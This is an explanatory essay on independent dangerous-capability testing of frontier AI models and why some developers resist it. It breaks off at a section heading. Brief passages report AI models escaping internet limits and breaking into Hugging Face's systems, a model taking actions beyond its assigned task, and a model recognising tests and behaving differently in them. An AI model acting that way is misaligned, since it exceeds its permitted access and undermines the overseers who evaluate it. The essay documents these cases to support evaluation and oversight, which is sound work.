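# Getting reluctant developers to submit to independent AI evaluation

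## What independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting on its own against its operators' wishes. The evaluation is independent, or third-party, when the body that runs it neither built the model nor answers to the company that did. That body may be private or part of a government. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies whose most capable models are at or near the state of the art. Some of them let outsiders test their models before release. Others refuse or agree only on terms that let testers find little, and testers cannot reach a few of them at all.

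Makers of cars and household products once objected to outside testing too, but most now undergo it. Ratings, bad publicity, the demands of large buyers and the law all played a part. Whether the same pressures would work on AI developers depends largely on what testing an AI model involves and what the tester needs from the developer.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, in mathematics or programming for example, that anyone can give to many models and score the same way to compare their abilities. A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a particular harm and identifies what a model would need to be able to do to cause it or help someone else cause it. The American and British governments' AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in three areas: biology, cyberattack, and the development of software and AI (US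 AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Evaluators can easily choose tasks that don't measure the harm they are concerned about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a quiz about pathogens, which may measure textbook microbiology and give little indication of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also warns that hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had this second problem when it began with public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player hunts for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and hardly represented the monitoring that a real defender would have in place.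 The institute moved to cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks that a model must work its way through.

Success in these tests shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may only have had a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into drawing out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A negative result is stronger evidence the more effort they put into this.

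Developers run evaluations of this kind themselves. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

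A company's own staff know the model best and have full access to it, but they also choose and mark the tests while working for an employer with a product to sell. Outsiders can help in several ways, which the Frontier Model Forum sorts into confirmation (re-running or reviewing the developer's tests), robustness (testing the model by the outsider's own methods) and supplementation (lending the developer expertise or extra staff). Supplementation is close to contract work, so a developer that buys only that has not really submitted to independent evaluation, even if its reports name many outside contributors.

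An audit covers more than these evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor would look at how the company guards its models against theft, how it uses them internally before release, and how it decides that a model is safe enough to sell. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of a model cannot settle such questions, because a model can do harm without ever leaving the company that made it. They sort audits into four levels of assurance, and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

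### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model. AISI's stated aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route into a company network by itself when the designers had planned for likely attacks and planted no weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

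The work began months earlier with the network. UK AISI's previous well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and contains a deliberate way in. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete it in April 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, reported that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had solved it once in ten attempts. Because several models can now solve The Last Ones, it is no longer very informative about the strongest ones.

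The replacement, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

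OpenAI then supplied a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. UK AISI ran the tests from 10 to 13 November, giving the model no internet connection or human help. In each test, the model had to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and about $168 of model usage; the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth), with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI said it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A British minister told Sky News that nobody had expected a model to solve the range before 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*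 (2026).

Twelve runs at the median price cost roughly $2,000, which is very little for such an important finding. That figure excludes nearly all of the test's expense, which was five months of specialist labor. Once a range exists, testing another model on it is cheap, provided the tester has access to the model.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, something UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute, which had designed the test itself, concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the criterion about novel attacks on hardened targets.

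Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits well. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the runs could not show whether a model would escape notice. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. UK AISI asked readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News. That seems fair for the models' skill once inside a network, but less clearly right for breaking in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

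Irregular, a private security company, had also tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, using its own challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, which Zero Energy could not measure, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. UK AISI tested the same model on a different target and saw it compromise a network that UK AISI describes as hardened. Testers have no agreed measure of "hardened", and the head start in Zero Energy may explain some of the difference in results.

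OpenAI published its own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after UK AISI's testing ended, and launched the model at about the same time. UK AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

### What the developer has to hand over

Researchers describe four kinds of access an evaluator can have to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its behavior. An evaluator with the weights can study what happens inside the model as it answers, and can retrain it to see how it behaves when it no longer refuses requests. Outside-the-box access provides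 information about the model and the company, such as training data, design documents, internal test results, and interviews with staff. An evaluator can have one kind of access without another, and an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense would need both the model's internals and the company's records.

Independent evaluators usually get little access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who gave more access typically did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

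An evaluator can run a test like Zero Energy with black-box access, because the test only involves giving the model a goal and watching what it does. More importantly, OpenAI let UK AISI use a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or limit help with hacking.

With those in place, a capability test mostly measures the safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attack on a network takes many steps, and a refusal at any of them can end the run. An evaluator with access only to the public version might see Astra fail more often than Sol and conclude that it was the less capable attacker, when it was far more capable but refused more often.

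The underlying ability matters because safeguards can fail or change. The same figures imply that 8.5% of the trick requests got through. Thieves might steal the weights and remove the protections. The developer may also relax them on purpose. Thesis9 noted that OpenAI offers approved security professionals a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards still affect the risk. UK AISI said that its results do not reflect the model in public use, and OpenAI said that it had launched the model with tighter protections and extra vetting. Measuring how well those protections hold takes a separate test with the safeguards on.

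### The testers, and the bodies that crash cars

A small number of organizations do most of the independent testing of frontier models:

- UK AISI, founded in 2023, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's civilian testing body and sits within NIST. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
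- METR is a nonprofit in California that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.
- Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their operators or pursue hidden aims.
- SecureBio is an American nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic.
- Irregular is a private company that specializes in cyberattack and defense.

The nearest counterparts to independent AI evaluators in the car industry are older and have steadier funding. Most are called New Car Assessment Programs, or NCAPs, and publish star ratings that let buyers compare cars.

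| Body | Began | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 1959 | US car insurers |
| US NCAP | 1978 | US federal government |
| ANCAP (Australia and New Zealand) | 1993 | Governments, motoring clubs and insurers |
| Euro NCAP | 1997 | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers |
| Global NCAP | 2011 | Charitable foundations |

IIHS did other road-safety research for decades before it began rating cars by crash test in the 1990s. Global NCAP works mainly in countries where no such program existed.

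An outsider can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it, because the model exists only on computers the developer controls. A crash-test body, by contrast, can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's consent. After release, anyone can pay to use most models, but only with the safeguards on, unless the developer agrees to lift them. Some developers, including the maker of Kimi K3, publish their models' weights, which lets a tester download and examine a model without asking, but by then everyone else can do the same. For its tests between 10 and 13 November, UK AISI needed OpenAI's consent both to access GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch and to have the safeguards off.

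## Which developers submit to testing, and the ways of holding out

OpenAI gave UK AISI the consent it needed. Other developers have refused, attached conditions or never received a request, and outsiders often cannot tell which. A holdout is a developer that does not submit to independent testing, or submits only on terms that make the test meaningless. Most large American developers now give at least one outside evaluator access, so the argument is mostly about the terms.

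### What counts as holding out

The plainest way to hold out is to refuse outright, turning away every independent tester that asks for a model. Meta has not gone that far. In June 2026 the US government was pressing it to share its models for review. Meta was then the only major American developer that had not agreed, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times story. Yet Meta has worked with two private testers, Apollo Research and Irregular, on Muse Spark, the model it launched that April, so it was holding out against the government's testers rather than against independent evaluation as a whole.

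Some developers may do the opposite and admit a government tester but no private one. They are not holdouts either. A government tester may know more than a nonprofit about real attackers, because it can work with classified information. But this arrangement relies on a single tester, which has political superiors. In November 2026 staff at the US testing center were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). (The center, apparently CAISI under a new name, was by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) If those superiors have a stake in the result, it is weaker evidence, however willingly the developer cooperated.

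A developer can also grant access that is too limited to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Leaving the safeguards on or limiting the number of attempts can have this effect. If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones reflects its true success rate, a tester with only five attempts would see only failures 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). With thirty attempts, this falls to about 4%.

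Access comes too late if the developer has already made the decision that the test results should inform. A test in the last weeks before launch may be early enough for dangers that start with public release, but not for dangers that arise inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared outside testing of eight developers' 2025 models against the EU's Code of Practice. It found that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

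Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside test timed to finish just before public launch would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, but as one of the company's own security steps.

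Control over publication is harder to judge, because a developer can have good reasons for it. A report that explains how a model broke into a network may help attackers. For GPT-5, OpenAI let testers freely publish tests they ran on the released model. Work done before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement, and testers needed the company's approval to publish it. OpenAI also had the final say over which excerpts went into its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. METR nevertheless published its full report.

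Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose letting the developer redact sensitive details while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A developer that can remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable fails this standard. It fails even if it never uses that power, because readers cannot tell whether the tester found nothing or could not report what it found.

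Finally, some developers are not holdouts but are untested because no one has asked to test them. There are few testers, and they have few staff. When METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. Testers may not have gotten to small or distant developers yet. But outsiders may not be able to tell these developers from ones that refused, because requests can be private. The government made its request to Meta in confidential emails, and the public learned of it because four people talked to a newspaper.

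These cases suggest a more exact definition. A developer is a holdout, for a given model and a given danger, if it has had a real opportunity to submit and at least one of these is true:

- No independent body tests the model for that danger.
- The access is too shallow for the test to reveal the danger.
- The result arrives after the decision it should inform.
- The developer can keep a bad result from everyone else who could act on it.

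The definition has to name a model and a danger because a company may submit to testing for one model or danger but not another. OpenAI submitted GPT-5 to tests of what the public might do with it, but those tests came too late to address the risks of using the model inside the company.

### Hard cases

Google DeepMind had outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. It gave them fairly generous access. At least one group had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, longer than any outside tester had with GPT-5. Google switched off the safety filters and let the testers choose their own methods. Its own staff then rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

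Readers who know neither the testers nor their conclusions have only Google's word that the work was competent and independent, though there can be good reasons to keep a bioweapons specialist's name private. Google had submitted to testing but was holding out on publication, unless its testers were free to take a bad result elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute does not record that they had this freedom.

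xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, is a stranger case. It told the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, before wide internal use, and that it had then released the same version they tested. They had a "helpful-only" model, meaning one without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and could publish after a company review. On paper these terms are better than OpenAI's. But xAI did not name the testers either, so nobody can ask them whether the account is true. "Unverified" is a fairer label than "holdout", and xAI could remove it by naming one tester who confirms the story.

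Some testers have an interest in the developer's success. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, which is normal in auditing and need not compromise them. OpenAI's nine external testers for GPT-5 included Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft does not answer to OpenAI, so its team fits the definition of an independent evaluator, but Microsoft is a major investor in the company. That makes its team a poor choice as the only tester, though it is useful as one of nine.

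Working on a developer's premises does not guarantee testers deep access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Although OpenAI had let them further inside than outsiders usually get, they had less than black-box access to the model itself, because they could study what it had done but could not run it again to see what it would do.

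### The record, developer by developer

The table covers each company's newest model with a usable account of outside testing. For several companies, that model is much older than the current one. The rows on 2025 models rely on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, much of which comes from the companies' own survey answers. "Unknown" marks a gap in the record and does not mean that nobody tested the model.

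| Developer | Model | Outside testers before release | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off | UK AISI published about two weeks after launch |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots | Anthropic published summaries; testers could publish after its review |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed groups | Black-box, safety filters off | Google wrote the reports |
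| Meta | Muse Spark (2026) | Apollo Research; Irregular (timing unclear) | Unknown | Meta reported a main finding of Apollo's; Irregular published its own page |
| xAI / SpaceX | Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | Helpful-only model | Testers could publish after company review |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown; agreement with CAISI since May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
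| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2026) | Unknown; NIST has tested it | Anyone can download the weights | NIST published |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 (2025) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only model, no query limit | Testers could publish after release without approval |

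OpenAI has the fullest record of outside testing. GPT-5's testers included UK AISI, Microsoft, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers of that model, which Irregular also tested. In a minority of cases, UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra take actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the limits of the task were explicit. This finding became public, which is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply suppress bad results, but others may have stayed private.

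Anthropic's row understates its recent cooperation. UK AISI has since tested Claude Mythos Preview, and METR spent three weeks at the company in March 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR's assessment was the first of its kind at any frontier developer, but it covered only part of the monitoring and tested Anthropic's defenses more than a new model's dangerous capabilities.

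Meta has changed the most. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, its 2025 model. A year later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* included Apollo Research's unfavorable finding that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had seen. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The evidence that this problem was minor comes from Meta itself, whose follow-up found signs of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or to the launch decision.

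Irregular ran a separate cyber evaluation of the model. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes multi-stage attack scenarios and narrower tasks such as reverse engineering and writing exploits. These results apply to Muse Spark as it was then. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta has already replaced it in its consumer assistant with Muse Spark 1.1, which it also offers to outside developers. Newer models have followed.

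Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most open terms of the eight companies. It let testers publish without its approval and set no limit on queries, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI capped them. The tester it named belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Z.ai described that work as covering "general safety issues", which could mean dangerous capabilities or something closer to ordinary content rules. It also mentioned outside evaluations of cyberattack and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

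The institute found nothing for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Western evaluators have tested Chinese models with public weights, but those tests don't show whether the developers would have agreed to them.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American government gets access to unreleased models through agreements that developers sign voluntarily. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renegotiated it to fit its priorities.

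Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow government evaluation before and after release, and developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but claims no power to delay a release.

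The later signers' public reasons do little to explain why they signed when they did. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said rigorous testing was essential to building trust and confidence in AI. That reason applied equally in August 2024, when Microsoft did not sign.

By May 2026 the models had changed, and the government's interest had grown with them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Reuters also connects the agreements with growing concern in Washington about cyberattacks and military misuse. The most likely explanation is that the government began to ask more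 insistently and refusing became awkward, but this is an inference from the timing.

The evidence of pressure is direct in Meta's case. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework that lets developers offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Within three weeks officials were emailing Meta about the agreement it had not signed. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and that "we hope to sign the agreement soon".

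That same month the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, showing that the government could issue orders as well as send emails. The order cannot explain the May agreements, which came first. It may have influenced Meta, although it gave little reason to think that signing would protect a developer, since Anthropic had been sharing models with the government for almost two years and still received the order.

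Meta's statement of 23 June shows only that it intended to sign. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that by December Meta was one of six companies that had promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor whom Meta picks and pays is no substitute for a government tester, so this promise does not show that Meta has agreed to government testing.

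Amazon's position is even less clear. It is not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May, or the six that promised to hire auditors. Yet Reuters called Meta the only major American developer without an agreement. Either Amazon had signed one without a public announcement, or the reporters did not count it as a major developer. The second seems more likely, since CAISI had publicized its other agreements.

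### What outsiders cannot know

A signed agreement does not show how many models a developer has submitted. NIST reported a total of 40 CAISI evaluations and said that some of the models were still unreleased, but it did not list the models or the results. It announced the total on the day that three of the five companies signed, so much of the work presumably concerned the other two. The evaluations could have covered most of those two companies' important models, or they could have been many small tests of a few.

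The government also kept its voluntary testing framework private after finalizing it in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer that says it follows the framework is doing so, or whether the framework is demanding.

The developers' published policies are too loosely worded to commit them to outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". Any of these companies could release a model that no outsider has tested without clearly breaking its promise.

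Surveys fill some of these gaps, but only for companies that answer. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers about external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI's unnamed testers are known only from its answer to the earlier survey, so without a new answer it is unclear whether xAI still uses them. The index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Moonshot.

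Refusals are probably the least visible part of the record. A developer has no reason to announce that it turned a tester away, and the tester has a reason to keep quiet if it wants access to the developer's next model.

Outsiders also know little about models that companies use only internally. Most third-party evaluators still test the versions a developer chooses to give them, through an interface the developer runs. If a company never offers its strongest internal model for testing, outsiders may not know it exists.

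## Why makers refuse, and what refusal tells an outsider

Developers rarely explain their reluctance, even when it becomes public, as Meta's did. They do not seem to oppose outside testing on principle, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports many recent calls for it from industry. They are more likely to object to particular tests and testers, and most of their likely objections follow from what a test requires of them.

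Some of these objections are sound. An outsider has to judge them before inferring anything from a refusal, because a developer with a good reason to refuse reveals little about its model by refusing.

### The objections to testing

Testing can expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential acquirers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive records at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize the records so that no outsider sees the originals.

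The confidentiality objection is also weaker when evaluators need less access. A developer can reasonably cite confidentiality when it refuses to open its training records, but a black-box test reveals little about how the company built the model, so the objection hardly applies unless the tester works for a competitor.

The security of the weights is a more serious objection, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights. But most outside testers never hold the weights, and the developer can shut off their access to the model at any time. A thief who took over a tester's account could still use a version of the model without safeguards until somebody noticed. The developer can reduce that risk by restricting the account to a few machines and monitoring its use. Testers who need the weights themselves can work on the developer's premises. The objection doesn't apply to a company like Moonshot,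 which lets anyone download Kimi K3.

Developers can also object that testing would delay a launch. UK AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra can hardly have delayed OpenAI, but deeper tests can take several weeks. Much of this work can run alongside the developer's own tests, so a developer that hands over its model in the last week before launch causes most of the delay itself.

Dealing with a bad result can take far longer than the test, because the developer has to fix the model or justify launching it anyway. A developer that waits while its competitors launch may lose customers to them. That complaint is fair, but it is a better argument for making every developer wait equally long than for exempting any of them.

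Legal risk is a stronger reason to refuse outside testing. Suppose an outside tester warns in writing that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the company launches it anyway, and someone uses it to make one. The victims' lawyers could use the report to argue that the company knew of the danger. However, the company's own tests leave the same kind of record, so refusing outside testing fully protects a developer only if it also avoids testing for such dangers itself.

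Some sellers may do that. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics of disclosure, Dranove and Jin (2010) describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to gather less information. In their example, a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbors, which would legally protect good-faith research and auditing that meets set standards and would be designed to avoid a gap in liability. A safe harbor should not excuse a developer that learned of a danger and ignored it. A written finding can also help a developer in court if the developer can show that it acted on the warning.

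A developer may doubt that the evaluator is competent, sometimes with good reason. Zero Energy had a setup error, and UK AISI and Irregular reached different judgments about GPT-6 Astra. Other fields have the same problem. Dranove and Jin cite a study that produced markedly different hospital rankings from the same data, depending on how the researcher adjusted for how sick the patients were. A second tester would help, as would letting the developer correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend provided that the developer cannot influence the conclusions.

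Developers also have some reason to distrust an evaluator's politics, at least in the case of the American government's tester, which has informal ties to the White House. After the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, a developer could reasonably wonder how the government would use what it learned from testing, even if the order had nothing to do with testing. Some developers may see private evaluators as activists, or as too close to particular companies. But a developer that distrusts one tester can invite another, so distrust of one does little to explain why it would refuse them all.

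Few developers would admit to fearing a bad result, and those that do fear one may raise any other objection instead. A tester can check for this by offering terms that remove the stated problem. If the developer cites trade secrets, the tester can offer a black-box test, and if it cites politics, a private or foreign body can do the work. A developer that answers each offer with a new objection is probably worried about what the test would find.

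A developer may be worried about a later result rather than the next one. Dranove and Jin mention research on sellers who withhold a good score because publishing it might oblige them to publish a worse one later. This could easily happen in AI, where models change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra did, so a developer that published a reassuring result for one model might have had to publish an alarming result for the next.

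A developer may also worry that disclosure would hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin explain that cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would reduce demand for every brand. A relatively careful AI developer could have the same worry about proof that models like its own can help build weapons.

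### The unraveling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should be able to infer low quality from a seller's silence. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest. The second-best seller is now the best of those still silent, so it gains by disclosing too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller in turn. This process, called unraveling, ends when only the worst seller is silent and buyers treat silence as an admission of low quality.

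Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, illustrate the steps with films. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50 from critics. Audiences then expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of 25, the average of the hidden ones, so a studio with a film rated 40 gains by showing it to critics. Once every studio with a film above 25 does the same, audiences expect only 12.5 from an unreviewed film, and more studios gain by showing theirs. In the end, only a film rated 0 stays hidden.

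If this worked for AI, nobody would need to compel developers to accept testing, because each would volunteer to avoid looking like the worst. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and describe them as often strong. The most important for AI developers concern proof, cost, the audience's skepticism and what the developers themselves know.

Sellers must be able to prove their quality, because a developer's claim that its model is safe is no more informative than silence if nobody can check it. Independent testers can provide this proof, but Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer that chooses which tests to allow can publish results that are true but misleading.

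The argument also assumes that disclosure has no downside for the developer. But disclosure can expose trade secrets, take up staff time, cause delays and create legal risk, so the developers' sounder objections weaken the argument. A developer with a fairly good result may still decide that publishing it is not worth the trouble.

Then buyers have to notice when a seller discloses nothing, and assume the worst. Dranove and Jin note that buyers may not know that ratings exist, may not understand them, or may draw naive conclusions when a seller has none. Hospital patients, for instance, may go on believing that their own doctors are above average. Most people who use a chatbot probably have no idea whether an outsider tested it for dangerous capabilities. A government department or large company can pay someone to find out, so it is closer to the skeptical buyer in the theory.

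Finally, refusal suggests a bad product only if the maker knows how good its product is. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone build biological weapons can't be refusing in order to hide a bad result.

### How much silence to expect

A small model shows how quickly the number of silent makers grows when the assumptions fail. Suppose that makers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Proving its quality costs a maker *c*, so a maker of quality *q* earns *q* − *c* if it discloses. Buyers cannot tell silent makers apart, so they pay each one the average quality of the silent group.

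Better makers gain more from disclosing. There is therefore a threshold, *t*, above which makers disclose and below which they stay silent. The silent group runs from 0 to *t* and has an average quality of *t*/2. A maker exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2

Solving this gives *t* = 2*c*. If disclosure is free, the threshold is zero and unraveling is complete. If disclosure costs 0.1, a tenth of the value of the best product, the worst 20% of makers stay silent. Some of them have better products than buyers think. A maker whose product is worth 0.15 stays silent because it earns 0.10 that way and would earn only 0.05 by disclosing.

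Now suppose that a share *n* of buyers are naive and take silence to mean average quality, 0.5. The other buyers still work out that silent makers average *t*/2. Across all its buyers, a silent maker now receives an average of (1 − *n*)*t*/2 + *n*/2, and the condition at the threshold becomes:

*t* − *c* = (1 − *n*)*t*/2 + *n*/2

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms in *t* gives *t*(1 + *n*) = 2*c* + *n*, so:

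*t* = (2*c* + *n*)/(1 + *n*)

With *c* = 0.1 and half the buyers naive, the threshold is 0.7/1.5, and about 47% of makers stay silent. Naive buyers pay 0.5 for these makers' products, which are worth 0.23 on average. The table gives the silent share for other values.

| Cost of disclosure | No naive buyers | A quarter naive | Half naive | All naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
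| 0.1 | 20% | 36% | 47% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 52% | 60% | 70% |

Even when disclosure is free, a third of makers stay silent if half the buyers are naive. So making tests cheaper for developers will not persuade all of them to be tested unless their customers also start asking for results.

Makers with no result to show have a similar effect. Suppose disclosure is free and every buyer is skeptical, but a share *u* of makers have never had a test, and buyers don't know which. Untested makers have an average quality of 0.5, which makes silence look less bad, so tested makers with results below *t* can hide among them. The silent group now averages [*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)*t*²/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*t*]. Setting this equal to *t* gives *t* = √*u*/(1 + √*u*). If a quarter of makers have had no test, a third of those with results keep them hidden.

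The situation in AI is similar, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer refused or was never asked. Testers could make silence more informative by announcing which developers they had invited, though they might lose some goodwill.

The numbers in the model are only illustrative. Nobody has measured what disclosure costs a developer as a share of its AI model's value, or how many of its customers would notice that a test was missing.

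### What happened when makers could choose

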